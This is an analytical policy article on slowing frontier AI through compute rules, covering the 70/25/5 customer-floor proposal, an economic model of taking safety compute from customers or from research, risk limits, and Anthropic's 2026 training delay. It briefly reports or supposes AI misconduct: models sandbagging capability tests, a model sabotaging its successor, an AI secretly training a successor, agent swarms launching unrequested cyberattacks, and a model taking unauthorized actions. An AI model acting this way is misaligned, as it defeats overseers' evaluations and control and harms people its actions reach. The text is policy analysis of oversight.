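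Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if inspectors can reliably tell what chips are doing, governments can let permitted work continue instead of shutting down whole sites, and will be more willing to sign an agreement. Exemptions also protect people whom nobody means to restrict. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for harmful uses of small models with that needed for common business and academic work, and concludes that a limit low enough to stop the harmful uses would disrupt much of this work.

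Exempting customers may win over the public but not the industry. The 2025 chip limits spared most ordinary users, and the cloud and chip companies fought them anyway. A research cap that exempted customers would still threaten the future models that AI companies are counting on for growth.

The main objection to exempting customer use is that the exempt inference can itself do AI research. Scher and colleagues left inference uncapped partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up that research much. They wrote that a treaty would have to control inference too once models could largely automate the research. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work, though it did none of it fully on its own. This weakens the reason for the exemption, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects AI to do a substantial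 share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

Barnett accepts this point. If a model could do dangerous research, inspectors would have to look for forbidden work on the chips that run it, or check that those chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. The 16 H100s that the draft allows have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Barnett says the weights of the leading downloadable models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so someone could run one of these models without any monitoring.

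Small exemptions also add up. Suppose a law limits the imaginary company to 15 units of research, but exempts 10 units for safety work, 10 for product testing and 5 for evaluating models. If half of the exempt work also makes models more capable, the company is using 27.5 units for research, nearly twice the limit. Even an exemption limited to outside customers has a gap, because an AI developer could buy research agents from a rival. The exemption would have to exclude customers who do AI research.

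Exempt use also funds more research and lobbying, and it makes society more dependent on AI. A government could try to limit this by making the exemption expire once models can do most AI research on their own. By then those models would probably be worth more to customers than any earlier ones, and withdrawing them would be harder than never allowing them.

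## A minimum share of compute for customers

IFP, Calero and the MIRI drafters all think a slowdown should spare customers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed causing a slowdown by reserving compute for customers. The US government would make each frontier AI company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would sell most of the compute their researchers gave up, so they should lose much less money than under a broad cap. But to comply in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have had to more than double the compute serving its customers, and it probably could not have found enough buyers at the prices it charged.

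### The 70/25/5 rule and the 100% version

The group wrote the proposal in about a week, in response to the employees' letter on pacing, and offers the percentages only as examples. It would start with a simpler measure, a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by setting the customer floor at 100%. A company could then use its chips only to run its existing models for customers, and any capacity it couldn't sell would sit idle. Nobody would have to decide what counts as research, because the rule would ban all internal use.

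Even a 100% floor would not stop progress completely. A company that saw the pause coming could generate training data in advance and use it afterwards, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models on fewer chips. The floor also leaves no compute for safety research. The group would like to allow some, but an exemption would bring back the problem of telling safety work from capabilities work.

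The 70/25/5 rule would replace the pause once auditors were ready, or come before it if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away. The minimum share for customers would slow research by itself. The group adds the safety share because it wants the freed compute to be used for making AI safer as well as for earning money.

Unlike a broad cap, which moves compute away from customers, a floor moves compute toward them, so revenue should rise and the company can keep paying for the chips it has reserved.

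The rule also ties research to sales. A company at exactly 70/25/5 has to sell 14 units of compute for every unit it uses for capabilities research. To double its research, it first has to double what its customers use. That favours companies with many users, and a startup with no customers could do no research at all. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post asked Claude how the rule could work for startups such as Safe Superintelligence, and reported Claude's answer that it would be difficult but probably doable.

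### How auditors would check the shares

Auditors would have to confirm that the inference a company reports as external served outsiders. The AI Futures Project would give them roughly the access of a trusted employee. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, since either would let them turn external inference into research.

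The safety share is harder to check, because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and the company understands its own work better than a regulator does. The group would therefore require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. If a company spent $100 million of that compute on a better training method, it would bear the whole cost, and its competitors could read the result for free. Auditors would then only need to check that the company published the work. A company could also meet the requirement by giving compute to safety nonprofits.

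A company that must publish its experiments may keep its best production code out of them, and safety researchers would then study systems unlike the ones that matter. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the system worked.

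Alternatively, auditors could judge whether unpublished work is really safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using its results in frontier models. The group considers this option competitive with publication, but it would need far more expert auditors, and their estimates would be easier to dispute.

Government evaluators would also measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and officials would adjust the shares if progress was too fast. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests, but the group expects auditors to catch most such cheating. The auditors would train the models further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and have AI auditors search the company's work for signs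 of cheating.

### The simulated slowdown

To estimate the effect, the group used an updated version of the model it introduced in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as superintelligence. In the simulation, the rule takes effect at "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, team members' medians ranged from 2027 to 2030.

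In the simulation, capabilities research gets its 5% of compute plus the equivalent of another 5%, because some of the published safety work would also make models more capable. Research therefore proceeds as if it had 10%, the same as under a 90% customer floor with no safety share. This assumes that a fifth of the safety compute helps capabilities. If half of it did, research would have the equivalent of 17.5%, and the rule would slow progress considerably less.

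The rule slows progress after Automated Coder but, like any constant share, adds most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak. Suppose that at full speed AI takes eight months to climb the first step after Automated Coder, four to climb the second, and two to climb the third. If the rule halves the speed of research throughout, it adds eight months to the first step and only two to the third. The group would prefer the reverse, partly because the AI available by the third step could do the most useful safety research. Starting the rule earlier doesn't fix this, because it delays Automated Coder itself but adds less time afterwards.

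As a rough guide, Larsen and Dean expect a 15% research cap to cause a one-year delay. A rule that leaves research the equivalent of 10% should cause a somewhat longer delay if it starts on the same date. But they think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

These estimates depend on a complicated model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, compared with 8 in METR's own model. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether AI's progress on longer tasks speeds up, could move the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simulated delay is counted from Automated Coder, so it could be right even if that date is wrong, but a government could impose the rule many years too early. The direction of the effect is much more certain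 than its size, since research with far less compute should go more slowly under almost any model.

More efficient software would weaken the rule over time. About 63% of Anthropic's compute would have gone to capabilities research and other internal work if its early 2026 split had applied to chips and safety had taken the 6% of research compute that Anthropic measured in July. Cutting that share to 5% would shrink it by a factor of more than twelve. At Forethought's rate of one doubling in efficiency every six months, it would take about 22 months for the 5% to support as many research agents as the 63% did, without any new chips. Efficiency might improve more slowly with less research, and experiments that need large training runs would not recover as quickly.

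Unused techniques could also build up into the overhang that Calero describes. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of the group's plan for an international slowdown, under which companies could study and publish algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use. A company that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once. Researchers could not test many new algorithms during a pause under a 100% floor, but they could still invent them and try them when the pause ended.

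### Finding buyers for twice the compute

If customers took a full third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, the company would have needed to give them 2.1 times as much to reach 70%. OpenAI, which used about half of its compute for customers in 2025, would have needed to give them 1.4 times as much. Anthropic would also have had to increase its compute for safety research about sixfold, from roughly 4% of its total to 25%.

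If customers had bought all the extra compute at the same prices, Anthropic's revenue for the half-year would have been $34 billion instead of $16.3 billion. The compute shortage of 2026 suggests that Anthropic could have sold some of that compute.

But customers' spending has grown much faster than the compute needed to serve them. Anthropic's cost of serving customers grew only 2.35 times in the year to the first half of 2026. If it kept growing at that rate and Anthropic added no chips, customers would use 70% of its compute after about ten months, or thirteen if they started at 27%, the share that Kahn's cost figure implies. Anthropic has been adding chips, though, and its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, so at those rates the customers' share would fall. The shortage may have hidden some demand, so these estimates are cautious, but they suggest that Anthropic could not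 have met the floor quickly without cutting prices.

How far prices would have to fall depends on how strongly customers respond to price cuts. The table assumes that Anthropic keeps the same chips and cuts prices until customers use 2.1 times as much. It also assumes constant elasticity, because the straight line used earlier for a 20% cut would be misleading for a change this large.

| Elasticity | Price cut needed | Anthropic's revenue, January to June 2026 |
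|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | $28.4bn |
| 2 | 31% | $23.6bn |
| 1 | 52% | $16.3bn |
| 0.5 | 77% | $7.8bn |

Anthropic's compute bill would be the same in every row because it would only be reassigning chips it already pays for. If elasticity is above 1, the floor lets Anthropic earn more in the short run and lowers prices for its customers. If elasticity is 0.5, revenue falls by more than half, and Anthropic would do better to keep its prices and switch some chips off.

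Suppose it did that, and the rule counted only chips in use. Anthropic would still sell 33 units out of 100. Those would have to make up 70% of its working compute, so it could run only about 48 units, including 12 for safety and just over 2 for capabilities research. The other 52 would stand idle. Its revenue would not change at first, but $4.7 billion worth of compute would go to waste over the half-year, much of it under contracts that Anthropic could not cancel. Weak demand would make the slowdown both stronger and more expensive. If idle chips counted toward the total, Anthropic would have to sell the extra compute cheaply, give it away or get rid of the chips.

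A company could also use more compute for each customer. It could let models think longer before they answer, which often improves the answer, or raise subscription limits. It might even run its models inefficiently on purpose, since the rule sets a share of compute and not a number of answers. That would still slow research without helping customers, but the company could later return to efficient software and quickly free many chips.

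The lower rows of the table become more likely if every company has to meet the floor at once, because none could fill its chips by winning customers from the others. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and that year's splits, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have had to sell about 700,000 more H100-equivalents of compute. That is just over 4% of the roughly 16 million Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide, but it is more than half as much again as the two companies' own customers were using. Prices would probably fall for other sellers of AI too, including firms that run open-weight models.

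Under the 100% version, American companies could keep earning revenue for months, but a long pause in improving their models might remove much of the reason customers pay for them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped improving their models. Since Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, customers could then get the same quality for little more than the cost of renting chips, and Anthropic could hardly keep earning $5 for each dollar of compute.

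### Limits on old models and on risk

Instead of the 70/25/5 rule, the government could allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Early on, when models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest, so research would lose little. Later, nine months might separate a useful assistant from a system better than any human researcher. In the group's simulation, progress under this rule is faster than under the 70/25/5 rule at low capability levels and slower at high ones. The nine-month rule also delays the point at which an AI could secretly train its successor to share its goals.

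In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026), Lifland rates a cap on research compute as about as good as such a delay, or slightly better. Politics aside, he would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect later. He was replying to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers to restrict which models companies use internally. A reader of the August post objected that a delay could let capabilities build up without any experience of how the models behave in use, and that it is hard to say when a model's training ends.

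The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk, because the speed of progress is only a proxy for the danger. Several independent assessors would study each company from the inside, estimate the chance that its work leads to a catastrophe, and average their estimates. In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation could lower that risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three companies, that works out to roughly 1% per company per month.

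A monthly risk limit permits more total risk if the rule itself slows progress. Three companies that each run a 1% risk per month reach a combined risk of 42% after 18 months, but 60% after 30 months. If regulation stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 30, each company's limit would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the combined risk at 40%.

A risk limit can encourage precautions that a compute share does not. A company that caught a model sabotaging its successor could lower its risk by switching that model off, while the 70/25/5 rule would let the company keep using it. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to agree on safer designs, even if these needed ten times as much compute. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster, which would give people more time to use capable AI for safety research.

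These advantages depend on assessors who can judge a danger nobody has faced before and resist pressure from companies. A hostile government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A compute share applies to every company equally, and a false report of it is easier to prove. The group would therefore begin with shares and move to risk limits once it trusted the assessors. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, is most interested in risk limits despite the difficulty. He also likes the idea of a minimum share for safety research, but sees obvious problems in defining it.

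### Law, access and China

The AI Futures Project says the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. A reader replied that no law allows it. An agency would need an existing statute, and none mentions dividing compute. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry in an emergency, but Congress wrote it to make factories produce more, and the Supreme Court had just rejected a similarly novel use of emergency powers to impose tariffs. The reader estimated that passing a new law and writing the rules under it would take four to six years, which is longer than most of the group's forecasts for Automated Coder.

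Congress could take years to pass the 70/25/5 rule, but others pointed out that it has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. They suggested drafting a bill now so that it is ready for the next serious incident. The group thinks state governments or an agreement among the companies might be enough for some of its proposals. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would use a part of the Defense Production Act that lets companies coordinate with some protection from antitrust law. That could be much quicker than passing a new statute, but it would bind only companies willing to join.

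Auditors' access is another weak point. The best example so far is METR's work inside Anthropic, but one reader noted that this access is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit threatened its research. Another reader wanted AI auditors to have the same legal right as bank examiners to arrive unannounced. A minimum share of compute is hard to enforce without such a right.

Several readers thought the proposal would let China take the lead. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but argues that Chinese companies would slow down too because they depend partly on copying American models and methods. It concludes that the US could slow down by about a year at most without falling behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage matters more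 as AI does more of the research. Unlike a limit on buying chips, a customer floor would preserve that advantage, since companies would keep their chips and could switch them back to research if China came close.

Some supporters of a slowdown would ask for less. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) wants companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of a large AI-assisted theft in 2026, scored 169. ptd admits that this commitment is not enough, because AI that beats top human experts at almost everything would score about 210 according to the AI Futures Model, but considers it achievable and a useful precedent. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that without work on such details now, policymakers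 may choose a flawed mechanism when AI progress frightens them. ptd's proposal sets no minimum share for customers, so a company could free up compute for safety by serving fewer customers, without cutting its capabilities research.

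## An economic model of who should give up compute

A company that has to do more safety research can take the chips from its customers or from its capabilities research. Most proposals for a slowdown would take them from capabilities research. Customers lose either way, because cutting that research delays better models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two losses and finds that, in his main case, customers lose less by giving up the compute themselves. In his model, taking compute from customers early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. But under other plausible assumptions customers lose less from the research cut, and Anthropic's 2026 accounts point toward cutting research.

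### The choice and its two limits

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company during a takeoff that starts at Automated Coder and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. He takes the length and danger of this period from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The other numbers in the table are mostly his own assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value at full speed |
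|---|---|---|
| x | share of compute for capabilities research | 50% |
| s | share for safety research | 5% |
| i | share for customers | 45% |
| K | the company's total compute | doubles every six months |
| F | capability, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end | reaches 1 after 18 months |
| S | safety knowledge | starts at 0 |
| P | probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI | 75% |

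The three shares use up all the compute, so more safety research always means less of something else:

x + s + i = 1

A regulator chooses the shares that make P as small as possible, within two limits. The first is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company. The second is a service budget, which caps the value that customers may lose compared with full speed. Gan sets this cap at 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service.

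Customers care about how much compute serves them and how good the models are. Gan measures the value of the service as

value = √(quality × i × K)

and discounts it by 3% a year. Because of the square root, four times as much compute is worth only twice as much. If customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%, they lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value. That uses up the budget and raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8%.

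### What makes the danger rise and fall

Capability grows at the speed

speed = φ × √(x × K)

where φ is the research productivity of the company's current model, which rises tenfold during the takeoff. The square root matters here too. Halving research compute slows progress by 29%, not by half. It delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months, and would delay it by 7.5 months if the company's stock of chips were not growing in the meantime.

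The danger at any moment is a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for another month, and k is the danger of moving up to a stronger model that nobody understands yet. Slower progress adds months of the first kind of danger without changing the total of the second. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge, S, halves both. If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, then P = 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39.

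Safety knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

At the usual 5% safety share, this learning halves the hazard of any given model about every eight months. The company gets half of that learning from watching its models in use, which needs no dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

### Why the end of the takeoff decides the cheaper source

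If customers give up the compute, research keeps its 50% and every capability arrives on its original date, but the company knows more about safety by then. Customers lose some service during the takeoff and nothing afterwards.

If capabilities research gives up compute, each capability arrives later, which gives safety work more time but also keeps each model in use for longer. In the main case, the extra time matters more. Moving a percentage point of compute from research to safety reduces hazard by 25% more than moving a point from customers, and delays the end of the takeoff by about three days. Customers then wait longer for good models and for the chips that capabilities research frees up when the takeoff ends.

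The cost of that second wait depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. In Gan's two extreme cases, customers' share jumps to 95% at the end if all of the chips can serve them and stays at 45% if none can. The table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of compute into safety when customers already fund a 14.8% safety share. Costs are in Gan's units of service value, and the whole budget is 3.61 units.

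| Source of the compute | Cost to customers | Hazard removed | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| Research, if all freed chips can serve customers | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Research, if none can | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

Customers do better by giving up compute now if their share of compute after the takeoff will be above 63.5%, because finishing sooner is then worth so much to them. Below that share, it is better to take the compute from research. Gan finds this break-even point by comparing the value of service just before and just after the takeoff ends. Raising customers' share from 35.2% to 95% increases that value by 64%, while raising it to 45% increases it by 13%. The break-even increase is 34%.

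Real companies probably fall between these extremes. In its filing, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that it may end up with leased infrastructure that does not suit its needs. Customers would also have to want the extra service.

### From 75% to 51%

A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken from customers' compute, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. With better timing, the same sacrifice lowers it to 51%. The best schedule Gan found starts by putting more than a third of all compute into safety, then lowers that share step by step until it is back at 5% when capability is halfway to its endpoint. If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

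"Early" is a little misleading, because capability takes about 15 of the 18 months to reach the halfway point. In a simpler schedule, customers get 24% of compute instead of 45% for about a year, safety gets 26%, and then both return to normal. This lowers the probability to 52%.

Early safety work protects against almost all of the danger, three-quarters of which comes in the last three months. Each percentage point of compute spent on safety early also displaces far fewer customer requests, because the company has only an eighth as many chips at the start as at the end. But Gan assumes that the company learns as much about safety from a percentage point of compute at either time. If it learned more from more chips, the advantage for customers would shrink or disappear.

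The next table compares the best schedules he found when only customers give up compute with those that may also cut research.

| Service budget | Only customers give up compute | Research cuts allowed, all freed chips can serve customers | Research cuts allowed, none can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the smallest budget, cutting research hardly helps. At the largest, a constant schedule that took compute only from customers would leave them with 4.3% of compute, and taking more from them would be very harmful. Research then has to be cut too, even if customers could use every chip after the takeoff. So Gan's main result depends heavily on the 11.5%, which he chose as a policy setting. A regulator who found a 51% chance of catastrophe unacceptable would need a larger budget and would have to cut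 research as well.

### How to value the services customers lose

The square root in the value formula implies that customers' demand has an elasticity of 2. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that the short-run elasticity is just above 1, which would make deeper and deeper cuts in service much worse for customers. With an elasticity of about 1.3, research should give up compute whatever happens after the takeoff, and the best constant schedule cuts research's share from 50% to 38%. With an elasticity of 4, customers should give up compute in both extreme cases.

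*State of AI* (2026) also finds that demand responds weakly to price overall. The study covers 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists switch to cheap models. But people also choose expensive models because they are better, so a comparison across models can't isolate the effect of price. The study also found some evidence that very cheap models led people to use AI for far more tasks, which suggests a higher elasticity in the long run. The evidence slightly favors cutting research but doesn't settle the question.

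A more basic problem is that the service budget counts customers' losses as if no catastrophe could happen. Raising the chance of avoiding one from 25% to 49% nearly doubles the chance that customers get any service after the takeoff. In Gan's numbers, service in the three and a half years after the takeoff is worth about 30 times as much as service during it, even if customers' share stays at 45%. If service is weighted by the chance that customers survive to receive it, the safer path would leave them much better off than full speed. A budget that used this weighting would allow far larger sacrifices, and larger sacrifices favour cutting research.

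### How well safety research works

The model requires an estimate of how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says that nobody has measured this. He infers a figure by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project offered the 40% only as an example of a limit on risk, rather than as the result of a pause.

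If safety research is less productive than that, the risk is higher at full speed and extra safety compute does less to lower it. The table uses a constant safety share of 14.5%, paid for by customers.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the main case | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Main case | 75.0% | 58.1% |
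| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

In the top row, customers give up about a fifth of their compute and the risk falls by one percentage point. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends on the judgement that safety research works fairly well. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as in the main case, slowing research is even worse than taking compute from customers, because it keeps dangerous models in use for longer while the company learns little.

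Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because a very capable AI still under human control helps to make its successors safe. If models stay as dangerous to use as they were at the end of the takeoff, and only further safety research reduces that danger, the same schedule leaves a risk of 99%. The choice between customers and research barely changes, since the break-even point rises only from 63.5% to 65.8%.

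The regulator could pick a reasonable schedule without knowing the productivity in advance. Gan tries 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety research does not also advance capabilities, a single constant schedule chosen beforehand comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant schedule for each version.

### Companies that do more research

In the main case, research gets half of all compute, close to OpenAI's split in 2025. If its share exceeds about 64%, taking compute from research costs less than taking it from inference, even when customers could use every freed chip. This is because losing one percentage point of total compute slows research proportionally less when research has a larger share, so the delay is shorter.

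At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, as did at least 62% in 2025. By Gan's rule, its extra safety compute should now come from research. But the 73% also includes safety work, free users and some internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%. The 73% is also a share of spending, while the model uses shares of chips.

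Gan adds an argument that does not depend on the model. Customer demand has historically exceeded supply, yet Anthropic keeps most of its compute for other uses, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator would have no reason to count that lead as a benefit to society and would also count the danger of the research, so it would cut research before it rationed customers further.

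### Rivals, politics and cheating

The company in Gan's model has no competitors that respond to what it does. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), he models three companies that race for a commercial prize and share the danger. If a law makes each company give 25% of its compute to safety, they raise research from 50% to 75% of compute, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. If research stayed at 50%, the risk would fall to about 46% according to his equations.

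The racing model exaggerates this response, because its companies earn nothing from customers and so lose nothing by dropping them. Still, the result suggests that a safety minimum like ptd's would work better with a limit on research. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that most pacing measures have to apply across the industry.

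The main model represents foreign rivals only as the 12-month deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies countries that might advance in secret during a pause. As their stock of chips grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, an agreement can hold for about 19 months.

Political opposition could block the cheapest schedule. It would nearly halve customers' share of compute at the start, while the company kept using half of its chips to build stronger models. The growing stock of chips would restore the original amount of service after about five months, but demand would have grown as well. Gan's model has no prices and treats all customers as one group, so he can't say whether hospitals or free chatbot users would bear the loss. Companies have not agreed to anything similar. In September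 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no share of compute.

The regulator in the model also sees exactly how the company uses every chip. But Anthropic says in its filing that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its estimate of safety compute relied on rough labels for a single week. Relabelling would therefore be hard to catch. Even if the company labels its compute honestly, some safety compute may also advance capabilities. If a fifth of it does, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less than the regulator expected. The regulator could therefore have justified more safety research, which would have lowered the risk by up to 5.9 percentage points.

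### Whether to spare customers every time

Gan's model is a good argument against always exempting customers from giving up compute. An exemption protects the service they have today, but taking the compute from research instead makes them wait longer for better service. With a small budget and plenty of use for the freed chips, that delay can hurt them more than giving up some compute now.

The model is a poor argument for a broad cap. In the model, customers' chips go straight to safety research, and research stays at or below 50%. A broad cap guarantees neither, so customers could lose service without getting any of the protection.

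Suppose the 70/25/5 rule starts at Automated Coder and a fifth of the safety compute also advances capabilities, as the AI Futures Project assumes. By the same equations, the takeoff would end about ten months late, and the risk would be about 19%. Customers would get 70% of compute until then, but for the last ten months they would have weaker models than at full speed and less than the 95% of compute they could have had by then. By Gan's measure, they would lose nearly twice the value of all the service they would have received in the original 18 months, or more than 15 times his budget. If none of the safety compute advanced capabilities, the takeoff would end 15 months late and miss the 12-month deadline.

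The customer floor would reduce the danger far more than Gan's cheapest schedule, but would cost customers more. People who think the risk at full speed is near 75% would probably accept a ten-month delay to cut it to 19%. Those who think the risk is a few percent, or that safety research achieves little, have much less reason to make customers wait.

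## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and kept selling its existing models. Eleven weeks earlier, in a September 12 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the whole industry to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the delay. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

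He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Researchers can see in today's models what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Calero gives a similar reason for slowing down late rather than early.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step, which takes no compute away from research.

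Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, and also counts Microsoft's chief executive among the supporters. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. The AI companies gave up little by agreeing, since none of them had to slow down until the others did, but Nvidia could expect to sell fewer chips if they slowed down.

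### The measures of November 30

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the measures Anthropic was already taking without one. Three of them limit what the company does with new models.

| Measure | How long | What it holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | at least six weeks, from November to January | the next generation of models | sales and smaller-scale research |
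| Release pause | until filters against misuse improve | customers' access to new frontier models | sales of current models |
| Waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | use of that model in capabilities research | research with older models |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before reinforcement learning improves particular skills. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had earlier stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them,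 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, lists some of the work planned for the extra time: fixing security flaws, setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning training data, and replacing some outside software with Anthropic's own. Better security could be worth having even if the delay itself achieves little, because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without Anthropic's safeguards.

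Customers kept access to all their existing models during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the two newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out only on November 9. Even if pretraining had started in November, the next model would not have reached customers for months.

Customers may notice the release pause sooner than the training delay. Eadicicco (2026) made the pause the headline of her report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause holds back products but not research. If Anthropic finished a stronger model during the pause, customers would have to wait for it, while Anthropic's researchers could start using it after 14 days to build the next one. Anthropic did limit full internal use of one frontier model until it had done further testing. A broad inference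 cap can also hold back products while research continues.

### What happened to the freed compute

Anthropic did not pause smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". That research uses chips, and postponing a pretraining run frees many of them. The paragraph announcing the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), does not mention compute, and neither do the news reports, so it is unknown whether the freed chips went to customers, to other research or to safety work, or stood idle.

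One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would use the time and compute for the later stages of training those models, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a mostly fake pause would lose Anthropic trust for very little gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. But Anthropic would not have to fake the pause, because it promised to delay pretraining and could keep that promise while using all the freed chips for reinforcement learning.

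Using the freed chips to serve customers could have been profitable. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on compute in six weeks. If the postponed run would have used a tenth of that (a share invented for illustration), the delay freed nearly $0.5 billion of compute. In the first half of 2026, customers paid more than $5 for each dollar of compute used to serve them, so the freed compute could have earned more than $2 billion if customers had bought all of it at those prices. However, Anthropic would need the chips back in January, so customers could use them for only a few weeks.

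### How six weeks become two or three days

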